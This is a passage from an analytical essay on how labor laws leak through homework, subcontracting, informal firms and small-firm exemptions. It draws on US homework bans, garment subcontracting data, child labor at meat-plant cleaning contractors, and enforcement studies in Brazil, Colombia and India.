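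Most of these women were mothers, and 79 percent preferred the factory. They mentioned the pay, the shorter hours and a home without the "everlasting clutter", as one of them called it. Flower workers were less happy, because some firms had kept the old piece rates when they brought the work inside. One manufacturer who wanted homework back admitted that nobody could earn enough working alone in the factory, whereas at home neighbors and children could help.

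Of the 264 families in which nobody got a factory job, only 35 had found other work by the time of the study, in the middle of the Depression. In 73 families, 14 percent of all those visited, the homeworker said that nobody in the household could take a job outside the home. Skinner concluded that the loss of homework had driven only 18 families to apply for public relief, partly because homework had paid them so little.

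### *Gemsco v. Walling*

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a national minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, which was to rise to 40 cents by 1945, or sooner in an industry whose committee recommended it. The Act covered homeworkers, and the Department of Labor's Wage and Hour Division at first regulated their work. Employers had to record the hours and piece rates for every batch of work, and homeworkers kept handbooks with the same information.

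This failed much as the lace industry's system had. In knitwear, 45 of the 56 employers the Division inspected broke the record-keeping rules, and about 70 percent of the 430 homeworkers it interviewed earned less than the minimum. In embroidery, 61.2 percent of homeworkers earned less than the minimum of 37.5 cents between January 1941 and July 1942. The share ranged from 23.3 percent in crochet beading to 90.2 percent in lace cutting.

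In 1943 the Division's Administrator raised the embroidery minimum wage to 40 cents and banned most homework in the industry, with exceptions similar to those of 1934. Embroidery firms challenged the ban, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Gemsco v. Walling*.

The Act required the Administrator to put the committee's wage into effect and to include in his order any terms he found "necessary" to prevent evasion. He had found that he could not enforce the wage while homework continued. Homeworkers and factory workers made the same goods, often for the same employers, so a firm that paid the minimum would be at a disadvantage against one that used underpaid homeworkers. The majority reasoned that without a ban on homework, the minimum would collapse for factory workers too. It also reasoned that Congress had plainly meant the Act to apply to embroidery, and so must have given the Administrator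 the power to impose a ban, the only means of applying it.

The embroidery firms had made this conclusion much easier to reach by accepting the Administrator's finding that only a ban would work. They disputed just his legal authority to impose one, so the U.S. Supreme Court never had to decide whether a milder rule would have been enough.

The firms objected that the ban was "experimental social legislation", a reform of how people worked that Congress had never approved, rather than a way of enforcing a wage. The majority answered that a measure needed to protect the wage does not become unlawful just because it has other social effects. The Administrator had also said that he was not judging whether homework was socially desirable.

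Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, asked whether the Administrator, if he could ban a way of working because it was hard to police, could also close a whole industry for the same reason. Roberts said that 40 percent of the industry's workers would have to give up working at home or lose their occupation. That share was near the top of the official estimates, which counted 8,500 to 12,000 homeworkers and 18,500 factory workers. The industry's committee had also recommended a wage for the industry as it was, without considering the effects of losing so much of it.

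Roberts also pointed out that the Senate's bill had expressly mentioned prohibiting homework, while the final Act did not. The majority thought this proved little, because the House had rejected the entire Senate plan and the general clause later returned in a compromise without its list of examples. Both readings are possible. Congress settled the matter in 1949 by expressly authorizing the Division to prohibit homework where necessary or appropriate to protect the minimum wage.

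The majority also held that the ban would cause no undue hardship, because most homeworkers could move into factories. It cited, in a footnote, the Children's Bureau's investigation of 75 firms, where 3,135 people had done homework before the codes banned it and 2,588 (82.6 percent) worked in factories afterward.

These figures match only the men's clothing and neckwear rows of Skinner's study. The two industries had 52 and 23 firms, and together their rows total 3,135 homeworkers and 2,588 factory jobs. The footnote leaves out jewelry, artificial flowers and tags, which raises the share from 57.8 to 82.6 percent. The omission may be justified, since clothing and neckwear are needle trades like embroidery, but the footnote does not explain it. Men's clothing supplied 83 percent of the factory jobs cited, and its strong union may have made it unrepresentative of other trades.

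### The seven bans and their partial repeal

In the early 1940s, the Division banned homework in seven industries: embroidery, women's apparel, knitted outerwear, gloves and mittens, buttons and buckles, handkerchiefs, and jewelry. Homework stayed legal in all other industries, subject to the minimum wage.

According to government figures, the share of knitwear employees who worked at home fell from about 30 percent in 1942 to 1.6 percent in the early 1980s. The D.C. Circuit considered it logical to connect this decline with the ban but called the causal link speculative. Official figures probably also missed many people who worked at home illegally. The government carried out only 75 to 80 homework investigations nationwide between 1975 and 1981.

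People who wanted the work challenged the bans. At hearings in 1981, home knitters from rural Vermont said they earned more than the minimum wage. Supporters of repeal pointed out that many rural areas had few factories and no public transport, and that some people had to stay at home with their children. The preference for factory work that women expressed in 1935 does little to answer this, because those women had already found factory jobs. But many of the Vermont knitters had no record of their hours, so nobody could verify their hourly earnings. The year before the hearings, the Department of Labor had sued a knitwear manufacturer in the state, and its investigators calculated that the company owed 58 homeworkers $40,673 in back pay.

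The Reagan administration lifted the knitwear ban in October 1981, and the garment workers' union and others sued. An appeals court restored the ban in 1983. It held that the Secretary of Labor had ignored narrower options, such as allowing homework only in rural areas or for people with family duties. It also found that the Secretary had not seriously considered whether repeal would bring back large numbers of homeworkers, or explained how inspectors would overcome the problems they had faced in 1942.

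The Department tried again in 1984 with certificates. A knitwear employer could use homeworkers after giving the Department its name and address, and the ban remained for everyone else. The Department argued in the Federal Register (1984) that a complete ban defeats its own purpose. A homeworker who reports low pay may lose her job, because the job is illegal. Her employer gains little by paying the minimum wage, since inspectors can shut down the homework anyway. Certificates would let the Department know who the employers were, and it could revoke the certificates of those who underpaid.

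In November 1988 the Department extended the system to five more industries, but not to women's apparel or hazardous jewelry work. Employers now had to test their piece rates, renew their certificates every two years and, in some cases, post a bond of up to $2,500 per homeworker to cover unpaid wages. Labor Secretary Ann Dore McLaughlin said the change "adds a measure of worker flexibility and economic freedom", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Apparel-Related Work in Homes Is Lifted*. The union's president, Jay Mazur, predicted exploitation and sweatshop conditions.

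The union sued again and lost. In *International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union v. Dole* (1989), Judge Gerhard Gesell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found strong evidence that homeworkers still faced the same exploitation as in the 1940s. He upheld the rule anyway, because the Department had considered the alternatives and had several years' experience with knitwear certificates. Flexibility for workers played no part in the decision, because both sides agreed that it was irrelevant under a law that allowed the Department to consider only what would protect the minimum wage.

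The evidence in the case did not favor either system. Between 1981 and 1987 the Department investigated 440 employers in the six industries still under the complete ban and found that 99 percent were using homeworkers. It required most of them only to promise to stop, or required nothing. When it returned to 39 of these employers, 35 were still breaking the ban. The union said this showed that the Department had not tried to enforce the ban, while the Department concluded that no ban could reach underground homework. Because there were so few penalties, the figures cannot show whether a well-enforced ban would have worked.

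Certified knitwear employers often failed to keep proper records as they had promised, and some homeworkers admitted that they guessed their hours. Inspectors spent much of their time on certified firms and investigated only 38 uncertified knitwear employers in more than three years, 37 of which were using homeworkers illegally. Twelve owed back wages, of which they paid or agreed to pay only 6 percent.

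The 1988 system was still in force in 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employment of Homeworkers in Certain Industries*, employers can obtain certificates to employ homeworkers in knitted outerwear, gloves and mittens, embroidery, buttons and buckles, handkerchiefs, and non-hazardous jewelry work. In women's apparel and hazardous jewelry work, the U.S. Department of Labor allows only individual certificates, for people whose circumstances prevent them from working outside the home.

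An individual applicant must normally have done homework in the industry before a date in the early 1940s (March 5, 1942, for women's apparel). Someone who was 16 on that day would have turned 100 by 2026. In practice, anyone younger must qualify through one of two exceptions in the Code of Federal Regulations, for unusual hardship or for work supervised by a state rehabilitation agency.

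## Subcontracting and who answers for the workers

When the industry codes of the 1930s banned homework, four of the firms in Skinner's study passed the work to contractors who opened shops. The work was legal in those shops, but the firms no longer employed the people who did it. If a contractor underpaid them, the contractor owed the unpaid wages.

Labor law usually still covers work that is subcontracted, unlike work in the family workshops that Britain exempted. A minimum wage applies to a sewing workshop no matter who ordered the shirts. But subcontracting separates control from liability. The lead firm sets the price, deadline and quality standard, and can refuse goods that are not good enough. Another company hires the workers, and the law normally holds that company responsible for following the rules on pay, hours and minimum age. The lead firm can therefore offer a price too low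 to cover legal wages and owe the workers nothing when they are underpaid.

### How an order reaches an undeclared workshop

Suppose a clothing brand orders 2,500 polo shirts at $5 each from a factory that has passed its building inspection. Fabric and trimmings cost $3 a shirt, which leaves $2 for sewing, overheads and profit. When the fabric arrives, the factory is busy with another customer's order. The manager doesn't want to lose the brand's business by refusing, so he pays a nearby workshop $1.40 a shirt to sew the cut pieces and keeps the other 60 cents.

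The workshop is not on the brand's list of approved factories and may not be on any government register. It spends 40 cents a shirt on rent, power and thread, leaving $1 for wages and profit. If a shirt takes 20 minutes to sew and the minimum wage is $2.40 an hour, legal wages are 80 cents a shirt, which leaves the owner 20 cents. Paying half the minimum wage would triple the owner's profit to 60 cents.

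The shirts go back to the factory, which packs and ships them under its own name. The brand's records show that an approved factory accepted the order and delivered it on time. If an inspector finds the workshop, its owner owes the workers $1,000. The factory can say that it hired an independent business, and the brand can say that it had never heard of the workshop.

These figures are invented, but real orders do take this route. In 2012 a fire at the Tazreen clothing factory near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killed more than 100 workers. The factory held goods for a large American retailer, although the order had gone to a different, authorized factory, according to *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021).

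### The fissured workplace

The economist David Weil, who ran the U.S. Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division from 2014 to 2017, calls this kind of arrangement the "fissured workplace". In his book of that name, he argues that large corporations have stopped directly employing many of the people behind their products. These corporations hand the work to smaller companies that compete fiercely for it, but still control the quality of what is sold under their brand. Weil blames this for falling wages, worse benefits, unsafe workplaces and rising inequality.

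Weil attributes the concentration of violations at the bottom of the chain mostly to how returns and costs change at each level. Every company needs a return, so less is left at each step down. Labor also makes up a growing share of costs, and is one of the few costs a small contractor controls. In testimony to a House committee, Weil argued that the incentive to cut corners therefore rises with each level. In the polo shirt example, wages are two-thirds of the workshop's costs, but would be about a fifth of the factory's if it sewed the shirts itself, since it also buys the fabric.

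Firms also have ordinary reasons to subcontract. A factory that needs embroidery on one order in ten may do better to pay a specialist than to buy the machines, and one with a busy season may need extra capacity for only a few weeks a year. A contractor that is better at the job can pay legal wages and still charge less than the work would cost in-house.

The 2021 ban did not reduce Mexican firms' output, though it should have if outsourcing had made them much more productive. This supports Weil's argument. But the ban dealt with workers supplied to another firm's site, so it is weak evidence about sending work to a separate factory with its own machines and skills.

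### What happened to 32,477 clothing orders

Subcontracting that a buyer has not approved is hard to study because the people who arrange it rarely write it down. Caro and colleagues obtained records from an unnamed company in Asia that matches clothing brands with factories and supervises production. The company kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people, and several brands whose clothes were made there claimed they had not placed orders with the factories inside. After the collapse, one of the company's divisions began recording which orders went to factories not on the list.

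The records cover 32,477 orders that the division delivered from 226 factories to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. Suppliers sent 36.4 percent of the orders to unauthorized factories. They had little reason to lie about where an order was made, since the company's inspectors already checked every order against its specifications and suppliers told them where to find it. Nobody told the suppliers that their answers were now going into a database, and nobody penalized them.

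Most factories never diverted an order, and a few diverted all of theirs. The last column of the table is derived from the study's other figures.

| Factories that diverted | Number of factories | Share of all orders | Share of diverted orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orders | 128 | 35.6% | 0% |
| Some orders | 72 | 57.9% | about 82% |
| All orders | 26 | 6.4% | about 18% |

A later article for managers, *Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca 2021), advises brands to start by dropping the factories that always divert their orders. Industry insiders call some of these "mock factories", which pass the audit and make nothing. Dropping all 26 is sensible, but it would have dealt with less than a fifth of the unauthorized subcontracting.

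The researchers used a regression to find out why a factory diverted some orders and not others, allowing for each factory's usual behavior. The best predictor was whether the factory had diverted its previous order. If it had, the next was about 31 percentage points more likely to be diverted, an increase that nearly doubled the average risk. A price 25 percent below the factory's usual price for that kind of garment raised the likelihood by about 3 points. Orders for major brands, meaning those with their own stores and website, were about 8 points less likely to be diverted.

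Factories were less likely to pass rush orders to subcontractors. They diverted 24 percent of them, compared with 38 percent of orders with more than two months' notice. The researchers attribute this to urgent orders tending to be for fashion items, which small informal workshops lack the skill to make. Plain garments are easier to pass on, and brands order them well in advance.

The strong link between one order and the next fits the view that factories subcontract when they are full, because a factory that is too busy for one order is probably too busy for the next. The article for managers presents capacity as the main cause. The research paper is rightly more careful, because a factory might also send out two orders together when they are the same shirt in different colors, and the data were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

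The 36.4 percent includes some orders that would have gone to the same workshops even without an approved list, because the factory was full, so it is not a leakage rate. An order counts as leakage only if it moved because of the inspections and standards that came with being on the list. The low-price result suggests that some may have, since an unapproved workshop can be cheaper by ignoring safety and labor rules, but the effect of price was modest.

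Not every unauthorized factory was bad. The researchers heard of an advanced one in China that had stayed off the list because certification was too much trouble. The records don't identify the subcontractors or describe their working conditions.

### Can a brand claim ignorance?

The researchers then tested whether a buyer could have predicted the diversions. They fitted simple models to the earlier orders and used them to predict which later orders would be diverted. The models were right 82 to 85 percent of the time when they used each factory's past record and the details of the order. Adding what had happened to the factory's previous order raised accuracy to between 92 and 94 percent.

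Without the factory's record, the predictions were poor. Models that used only details such as price, notice and order size were right 51 to 67 percent of the time and missed at least two-thirds of the diverted orders. Guessing that no order would be diverted was right 48 to 62 percent of the time.

UCLA Anderson Review's *How Brands Can Anticipate Unauthorized Subcontracting of Apparel Manufacturing* reports that brands already have the information they need. They do have the prices and dates, but they have a factory's record of diverting orders only if somebody has asked and written down the answers, which the company in the study began to do only after Rana Plaza. For a supplier with no record, a separate model based on its other characteristics was right 63 to 80 percent of the time, but the researchers needed other suppliers' records to build it.

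A brand can therefore be telling the truth when it says it did not know where an order went, but it is harder to believe that it could not have known. In this supply chain, when a supplier diverted an order, the company's inspector went to the unauthorized factory on the buyer's behalf, though only to examine the clothes and not the fire exits or the payroll.

A brand may also prefer not to ask whether its suppliers divert orders, because where liability depends on knowledge, a list of diverted orders is evidence against the brand that keeps it. The risk of bad publicity gives brands a reason to ask. The British fashion company Boohoo lost more than £1.5 billion in market value in 2020 after the *Sunday Times* reported that people making its clothes earned less than the minimum wage, even though Boohoo said the factory was not a direct supplier.

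These results may not hold for the whole clothing industry. They come from eight months of one division's business, almost all of it for North American buyers. Only 2.2 percent of the orders were for major brands, so the study provides the least evidence about the companies that most often claim ignorance in public. Factories in Bangladesh reported diverting 0.15 percent of their orders, compared with about half in China, Cambodia and Vietnam. They may have stopped diverting orders after the Rana Plaza collapse, or become warier of reporting it.

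The accuracy might also fall once brands act on the predictions. Suppliers were candid because honest answers had no consequences for them. If brands began cancelling orders based on those answers, some suppliers would answer differently. The researchers cite a theoretical model by Plambeck and Taylor in which more auditing leads a supplier to put its effort into hiding subcontracting instead of avoiding it. There would also be false alarms. In the test with the most past data, the model that used factory records wrongly flagged 28 percent of the orders that had stayed at their assigned factories.

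### Children who cleaned American meat plants

American slaughterhouses often hire contractors to clean their machinery overnight. Federal law bars anyone under 18 from this work, whoever employs them. In August 2022 the Labor Department began investigating Packers Sanitation Services, one of the country's largest cleaning contractors for food plants. The department found at least 102 children aged 13 to 17 cleaning equipment such as brisket saws and head splitters at 13 plants in eight states, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *More than 100 children illegally employed in hazardous jobs, federal investigation finds* (2023). At least three had been injured. The contractor's systems had flagged some of the workers as minors, but the company ignored the flags.

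The Department sued in November 2022, and a federal judge in Nebraska issued a restraining order the next day. In December the company accepted a court order to obey the law nationwide and hire an outside compliance specialist. It paid the maximum penalty of $15,138 per child, or about $1.5 million in all. Only the contractor was penalized, though 53 of the children had worked in plants owned by the meat company JBS and 27 in plants owned by Cargill.

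Other contractors also employed children. Fayette Janitorial Service paid $649,304 after investigators found 24 children, some as young as 13, working at a Perdue Farms poultry plant in Virginia and a Seaboard Foods plant in Iowa. In 2022, a machine severely injured a 14-year-old cleaner's arm at the Perdue plant. In January 2025, the Department announced that QSI had employed 54 children at 13 plants (Funk, 2025, *Labor Department puts spotlight on slaughterhouses that use child labor*).

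Perdue ended its contract with Fayette, but changing contractors may not solve the problem. Pork Business' *Sanitation Contractor Fined for Using Child Labor at Sioux City Pork Plant* reports that a court ordered a different cleaning company, Qvest, to pay $171,919 for employing 11 children at a pork plant in Sioux City, Iowa. Feed Strategy's *Seaboard cleaning contractor fined again by DOL for violating child labor laws* identifies the plant as Seaboard Triumph's, so children had worked for two separate contractors at Seaboard operations in Iowa.

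The Fayette case also led to criminal charges against managers at the contractor. Homeland Security investigators concluded that 339 of Fayette's 353 employees at the Perdue plant were probably using false identities, and many of them attended the local high school (Flynn, 2026, *Sentence scheduled for former janitorial services manager who forged IDs for hundreds*). John Mitchum, a division manager, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and aggravated identity theft, and the court set his sentencing for September 17, 2026. The company's regional human resources manager pleaded guilty to the same charges, WTKR reported. A meat company could fairly say that forged papers had deceived it, but the contractor could not, because its own managers had helped to obtain them.

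In January 2025 the Department turned to the plant owners. JBS agreed to provide $4 million for affected children and communities, ban child labor in its cleaning contracts and hire a specialist to carry out unannounced audits, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor secures agreement with JBS USA* (2025). The $4 million was less than 0.01 percent of the parent company's annual sales. The audits probably matter more, because JBS controls the building and can see who comes in at night.

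The Department went further with Perdue, in a case involving different workers. A staffing agency had supplied children to debone and pack chicken at the Virginia plant, and investigators found that Perdue and the agency had employed them jointly. Perdue settled, so no court tested that finding. The company agreed to pay $4 million in restitution and a $150,000 penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor reaches agreement with Perdue Farms*. The Department also found that Perdue had broken the "hot goods" rule, which forbids shipping products from an establishment where children have worked illegally. That rule gives a plant owner a strong reason to care about a contractor's employees. Bloomberg Law's *Perdue Farms Found Jointly Liable For Illegal Child Labor* (2025) called it rare for the Department to hold a company responsible as a joint employer for its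 subcontractors' violations.

It is too early to tell whether this pressure has reduced child labor in meat plants. *Child Labor* (2026), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the number of violations the Department cites each year across all industries has generally risen since 2015. The rise may reflect more violations, more effort to find them, or both. The Department disbanded its interagency task force on child labor in 2025.

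These cases are weaker evidence of leakage than they seem. They show that contractors employed children illegally and that plant owners at first paid nothing, but not that the child labor law caused the owners to contract out their cleaning, or that children had once done the same work on the owners' payrolls. A company might hire a cleaning contractor to save money or avoid managing a night shift, and gain the legal protection incidentally.

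### Italian workshops and luxury brands

Italian judges have intervened in the lead firms themselves. In April 2024 the Court of Milan placed Giorgio Armani Operations, part of the Armani group, under judicial administration. Under this measure, a court-appointed administrator oversees changes to how a business is run. The court did the same to Manufactures Dior in June. Investigators had found exploited workers in Chinese-owned workshops around Milan that made the brands' bags and accessories. Some workers making Dior bags slept where they worked. One supplier charged €53, excluding materials such as leather, to make a bag that sold for €2,600.

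Police said that the approved supplier in the Armani case had little real production capacity and depended on the Chinese-owned workshops, much like the "mock factories" in Asia. The court faulted both fashion companies for failing to supervise their suppliers, so not knowing about the workshops counted against them. It did not convict either company of a crime or treat it as the workers' employer. The court lifted both orders early, in February 2025, after the companies improved their controls. Later that year it placed Valentino Bags Lab and Loro Piana under administration on similar grounds.

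### Escaping a rule and paying less within it

Much subcontracting lowers pay without escaping any labor law. Weil and Goldman's *Labor Standards, the Fissured Workplace, and the On-Demand Economy* points out that a business tends to pay its own employees more than a contractor pays people to do similar work for it. Suppose a meat company pays its own adult cleaners $22 an hour, a contractor would pay $16, and the minimum wage is $12. Switching to the contractor costs each cleaner $6 an hour, but the company could legally have hired cleaners at $16 itself. This is not leakage, because no restricted practice has moved.

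If the contractor pays $9 or sends a 14-year-old, it is doing something that would also be illegal for the meat company. This is leakage if the law led the meat company to move the work to someone less likely to be caught or less able to pay a fine. Firms can also use contract workers to keep their own headcount below the size at which a law applies, which may let them avoid the rule without anyone breaking it.

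A low enough contract price can turn a legal saving into an illegal one. In the polo shirt example, the workshop received $1.40 a shirt and could pay the minimum wage with 20 cents to spare. At $1.10, it would have 70 cents left after rent, power and thread to cover 80 cents of legal wages. The owner would have to refuse the order, lose money on it or underpay the workers. The factory that set the price would not have broken any wage law unless the country had banned such subcontracting or imposed joint liability, which makes the lead firm answerable for its subcontractors' breaches.

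## Informal firms and small-firm exemptions

The law might have exempted the workshop that sewed the diverted polo shirts as a small business if it had only nine workers. If it had forty, the law probably covered it, but inspectors couldn't enforce the law there because they didn't know where the workshop was.

People tend to call both exempt firms and firms that evade the law informal, but the remedies differ. An exempt firm breaks no rule, so more inspectors would change nothing, and only an amendment to the law can cover it. Extending coverage does nothing about a firm that is already covered but has never been inspected. Registered firms that keep some workers off the books are also covered and breaking the law, but inspectors at least know their addresses.

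In Brazil, inspectors who find a violation at a business with up to ten employees normally let it correct the problem before a second visit, according to *When the Inspector Knocks at the Door* (Lira, Freguglia and colleagues, 2026). Firms do not get this leniency for employing unregistered workers.

### A minimum wage that covers part of the market

In the 1970s the economists Finis Welch, Edward Gramlich and Jacob Mincer modeled what happens when a minimum wage covers only some employers. In Welch's 1974 model, covered employers cut jobs, and the people who lose them look for work in the uncovered sector, where the added competition for jobs lowers wages.

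Suppose 1,000 people earn $10 a day, 600 of them in the covered sector and 400 in the uncovered sector. Each dollar added to the daily wage eliminates 60 covered jobs and 40 uncovered jobs. A minimum wage of $12 therefore cuts covered jobs to 480. The other 120 people can all find uncovered work only if the wage there falls by $3, to $7. In total, the 480 people who keep covered jobs gain $960 a day, while the 520 in uncovered jobs lose $1,560 a day.

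If the aim is to end jobs that pay less than $12, the covered sector has 600 fewer of them and the uncovered sector has 120 more, a leakage rate of 0.2. That low rate does not count the substantial harm to the 400 people who were in the uncovered sector all along, whose pay has fallen by 30 percent.

Gramlich and Mincer, both writing in 1976, allowed for people who would rather wait for a covered job than work for $7. In a simple form of this model, everyone who holds or wants a covered job has the same chance of getting one. People then move between waiting and uncovered work until

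*uncovered wage = minimum wage × covered jobs ÷ (covered jobs + people waiting)*

The third row of the table applies this formula to the example, and the last row applies it to a covered sector that loses only 30 jobs.

| | Covered jobs | Uncovered jobs | People waiting | Uncovered wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum wage | 600 | 400 | 0 | $10.00 |
| $12 minimum, nobody waits | 480 | 520 | 0 | $7.00 |
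| $12 minimum, some wait | 480 | 410 | 110 | $9.76 |
| $12 minimum, some wait, few covered jobs lost | 570 | 367 | 63 | $10.81 |

In the last row the uncovered wage rises. In the model, this happens whenever the covered sector's total pay rises, here from $6,000 to $6,840 a day, because people then leave uncovered work in the hope of getting a covered job.

### Informal wages in Latin America

Informal wages rose with the minimum wage in several Latin American countries, whereas Welch's version predicts that they fall. Maloney and Núñez (2004) found many informal workers earning exactly the legal minimum, a sign that the minimum influenced their pay. Lemos (2009) found that increases in Brazil's minimum raised wages in both the formal and informal sectors, with little evidence of job losses. Khamis (2013) found a larger effect on informal wages than on formal ones in Argentina.

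Brazilian economists call this the lighthouse effect. Employers who ignore much of labor law still seem to use the minimum wage as a guide to fair pay, and workers can use it in bargaining. Informal wages could also rise because some workers wait for covered jobs, as in the last row of the table, but that would not explain why so many people earn exactly the minimum.

The simple model also fits these countries badly because it treats the informal sector as exempt from the minimum wage. Most informal employees in Latin America are legally entitled to the minimum wage, so an employer who pays them less breaks the law. An employer can also comply in part by paying the minimum but keeping the worker off the books to avoid payroll taxes. Lira and colleagues think such partial compliance describes Brazilian firms better than a strict division into formal and informal.

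Gindling and Terrell (2009) found that the minimum wage in Honduras raised pay only in medium-sized and large firms. Pignatti (2026) reports in *Labor-Law Compliance in an Informal Labor Market* that more than a third of Colombian workers earn less than the minimum wage.

### Indian firms near the size limits

In 1878 Britain stopped using a threshold of 50 workers to classify factories, but India's labor laws had several thresholds based on the number of workers until 2025. The Factories Act of 1948, which regulated safety, hours and leave, applied to workplaces with at least ten workers if they used power and at least twenty if they did not. Under the Industrial Disputes Act, a factory with at least 100 workers needed government permission to lay people off or close.

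If labor rules apply only above a certain number of workers and are expensive to follow, firms should bunch just below that number. Amirapu and Gechter (2020) used India's 2005 economic census and found fewer establishments with ten or more workers than expected from the number of smaller ones. From this gap, they estimated that the rules that apply at ten workers raised labor costs by 35 percent per worker. The increase was larger where firms were more exposed to corruption, so some of it may have been bribes to inspectors. Hsieh and Olken (2014) looked for bunching below 100 workers and found little, although many economists had blamed the 100-worker rule for India's shortage of large factories.

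The census relied on what owners reported. Researchers therefore cannot use it to distinguish an owner who evaded the law by reporting only nine of twelve workers from one who really had nine and was exempt.

Factories could also grow past 100 workers by using contractors' employees. These workers did not count as the factory's own under the dismissal rules, so the factory could let them go by ending the contract. They were still included in the headcount under the Factories Act, so using them did not help a factory stay below that law's threshold of ten workers.

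Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis (2021) found that contract workers' share of employment in manufacturing firms with more than 100 workers rose from 20 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2015. They attribute part of the increase to a 2001 Supreme Court decision that made firms less likely to have to take contract workers onto their own payrolls. Chaurey (2015) found that when good rains raised local demand, factories in states with stricter labor laws hired more contract workers than factories elsewhere. Both findings suggest that firms relabeled jobs to get around the dismissal rules. But contract workers are also cheaper, so firms would have used some of them anyway.

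### The dispute over Besley and Burgess

The best-known evidence that Indian labor law pushed production into the informal sector comes from Besley and Burgess (2004). They scored each state amendment to the Industrial Disputes Act between 1958 and 1992 as favoring workers (+1), favoring employers (−1) or neutral (0), and added up each state's scores over time. In states that shifted the law in workers' favor, registered manufacturing had lower output, employment and investment, while unregistered manufacturing produced more.

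Bhattacharjea (2006) objected to the scoring. Gujarat, for example, counted as pro-worker because of one amendment, which allowed a fine of 50 rupees a day for employers who failed to nominate members to a joint management council. This amendment seems very unlikely to have driven factories into the informal sector. The main result also disappeared when Besley and Burgess allowed each state its own long-run trend. The law could still have had an effect, since a law whose effects build up slowly would itself change a state's trend. But the study cannot separate the law from anything else that made some states' industries grow more slowly.

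The 100-worker rule is also unlikely to make a factory leave the registered sector. A firm could avoid the rule by staying at 99 workers and still be registered under the Factories Act. India's unregistered manufacturers are mostly plants too small for the act to cover, plus some that should have registered but did not. If production moved to unregistered plants, the added cost of employing ten or more workers is a more plausible cause.

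### India's new labor codes

On November 21, 2025, India replaced 29 central labor acts with four codes, according to a government answer in Lok Sabha's *Implementation of Four Labour Codes* (2025). Under the new Industrial Relations Code, only establishments with 300 or more workers need prior permission for layoffs and closures, a figure that PRS Legislative Research's *Industrial Relations (Central) Rules, 2026* confirms. The threshold for standing orders, which are written rules on things like discipline and leave, also rose to 300, according to a legal update on Mondaq. The safety code doubled the number of workers at which a workplace counts as a factory, to 20 for those using power and 40 for those without it.

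These changes remove the reason to stop at 99 workers by exempting plants with 100 to 299 workers, which can now do openly what they might once have done through contractors. Leakage may fall even as more workers lose protection. The Code on Wages instead widens protection by extending the minimum wage from listed occupations to all employees. Workers who still earn less than the minimum will mostly be people whom the law covers but inspectors do not reach.

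Much of this depends on the states, whose rules govern most private employers. In September 2026 the Labour Secretary said that ten states had published their rules and the rest might do so by October 31, according to Business Standard's *All states, UTs may notify labour code rules by Oct 31* (2026). The rest did not do so, and by October only six states and territories had issued rules under all four codes, an industry federation told Business Standard for *Labour codes' first year marked by state-level delays, regulatory gaps* (2026). A senior ministry official said that 14 or 15 still had to issue them. Hindustan Times' *One year since labour reforms introduced, only 3 states notify, enforce rules* (2026) gives a lower count, perhaps because it also considers enforcement.

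Thresholds and inspection rules therefore differ by state. A firm could choose a state for its lax rules, as New York manufacturers once did with homework, but it is too early to tell whether any have.

### What more inspection does

Studies in Brazil and Colombia test what happens when the law stays the same and enforcement changes. A simple comparison of places with many and few inspections would be misleading, because governments may send inspectors where informality is already high, and richer places may have both more inspectors and less informality.

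Rita Almeida and Pedro Carneiro used geography to get around this problem in Brazil. Inspectors travel from local offices to the firms they visit, so distant towns are harder to inspect. Almeida and Carneiro's *Inequality and Employment in a Dual Economy* (2007) uses a measure that combines distance with the number of inspectors in each state. *The Efficiency-Equity Trade-off of Labor Market*, which follows their method, measures distance in hours of travel.

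Almeida and Carneiro find, in *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Informality*, that more enforcement made some informal workers want formal jobs, which is the opposite of leakage. Where inspections were frequent, employers provided more of the benefits required by law and recovered the cost by paying lower wages. Wages at the bottom of the pay scale were rigid, so the worst-paid formal jobs gained benefits without losing pay and became more attractive. However, Lira and colleagues report that the pair's 2009 study found that employment fell by 0.47 percent and hiring by 0.38 percent as enforcement increased.

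The main doubt is whether distance affects informality only through inspections. A town far from a labor office may also have worse roads, fewer customers and less access to credit, which could keep its firms small and unregistered. Accounting for the number of inspectors in each state helps, because distance should matter less where there are few inspectors to send. But this does not settle the question if states assign inspectors according to local needs.

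Lira and colleagues studied 50,639 Brazilian establishments with 10 to 499 employees that inspectors visited exactly once between 2007 and 2017, comparing those already inspected with those not yet inspected. Over the next three years, inspection reduced employment by 7.8 percent, or about two jobs at an average establishment with 30 employees. Most of the decline came from less hiring. Establishments fined for informality grew slightly, largely because they registered people who already worked there.

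The employment records contain only formal jobs, so a firm that replaced registered workers with unregistered ones would appear to have shrunk. The researchers also tracked the people employed at the time of inspection and found no lasting fall in their formal employment, so existing staff do not seem to have moved into informal work. It is unknown whether the people these firms would otherwise have hired ended up in informal jobs. The study also leaves out workplaces that closed and the more than half a million that had several inspections, which probably include some of the worst offenders.

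Firms caught with unregistered workers may do worse in the long run. Santos (2024), in *How Does the Enforcement of Labor Market Regulations Affect Informality and Firms*, reports that such firms in Brazil registered their workers and then stopped growing, while firms not yet caught continued to expand. A study using random inspections in Mexico found that employment fell, partly because more workers left or lost their jobs.

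Pignatti's study of Colombia is the best test of leakage from registered to unregistered firms, because it covers workers in both. The United States required Colombia to hire more labor inspectors as a condition of a trade agreement, and Colombia increased their number from 353 in 2010 to 771 in 2015. The labor ministry used a formula to divide the new posts among the country's departments (regions) and rounded the results, so a department with a score of 3.4 was due three inspectors and one with 3.6 was due four. Pignatti used survey data on nearly 2.4 million people to compare otherwise similar departments that were due different numbers of inspectors because of rounding.

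Each additional inspector reduced the probability of working off the books in a registered firm by 4 percent. Pignatti found no effect on informal work in unregistered firms and no change in total employment. Inspectors were supposed to visit unregistered firms too, but these are harder to find and inspectors apparently rarely visited them. Registered manufacturers recovered about 40 percent of the rise in salary costs by paying less in payroll contributions, which labor inspectors do not check. Some of the evasion thus shifted from labor law to payroll contributions within the same firms.

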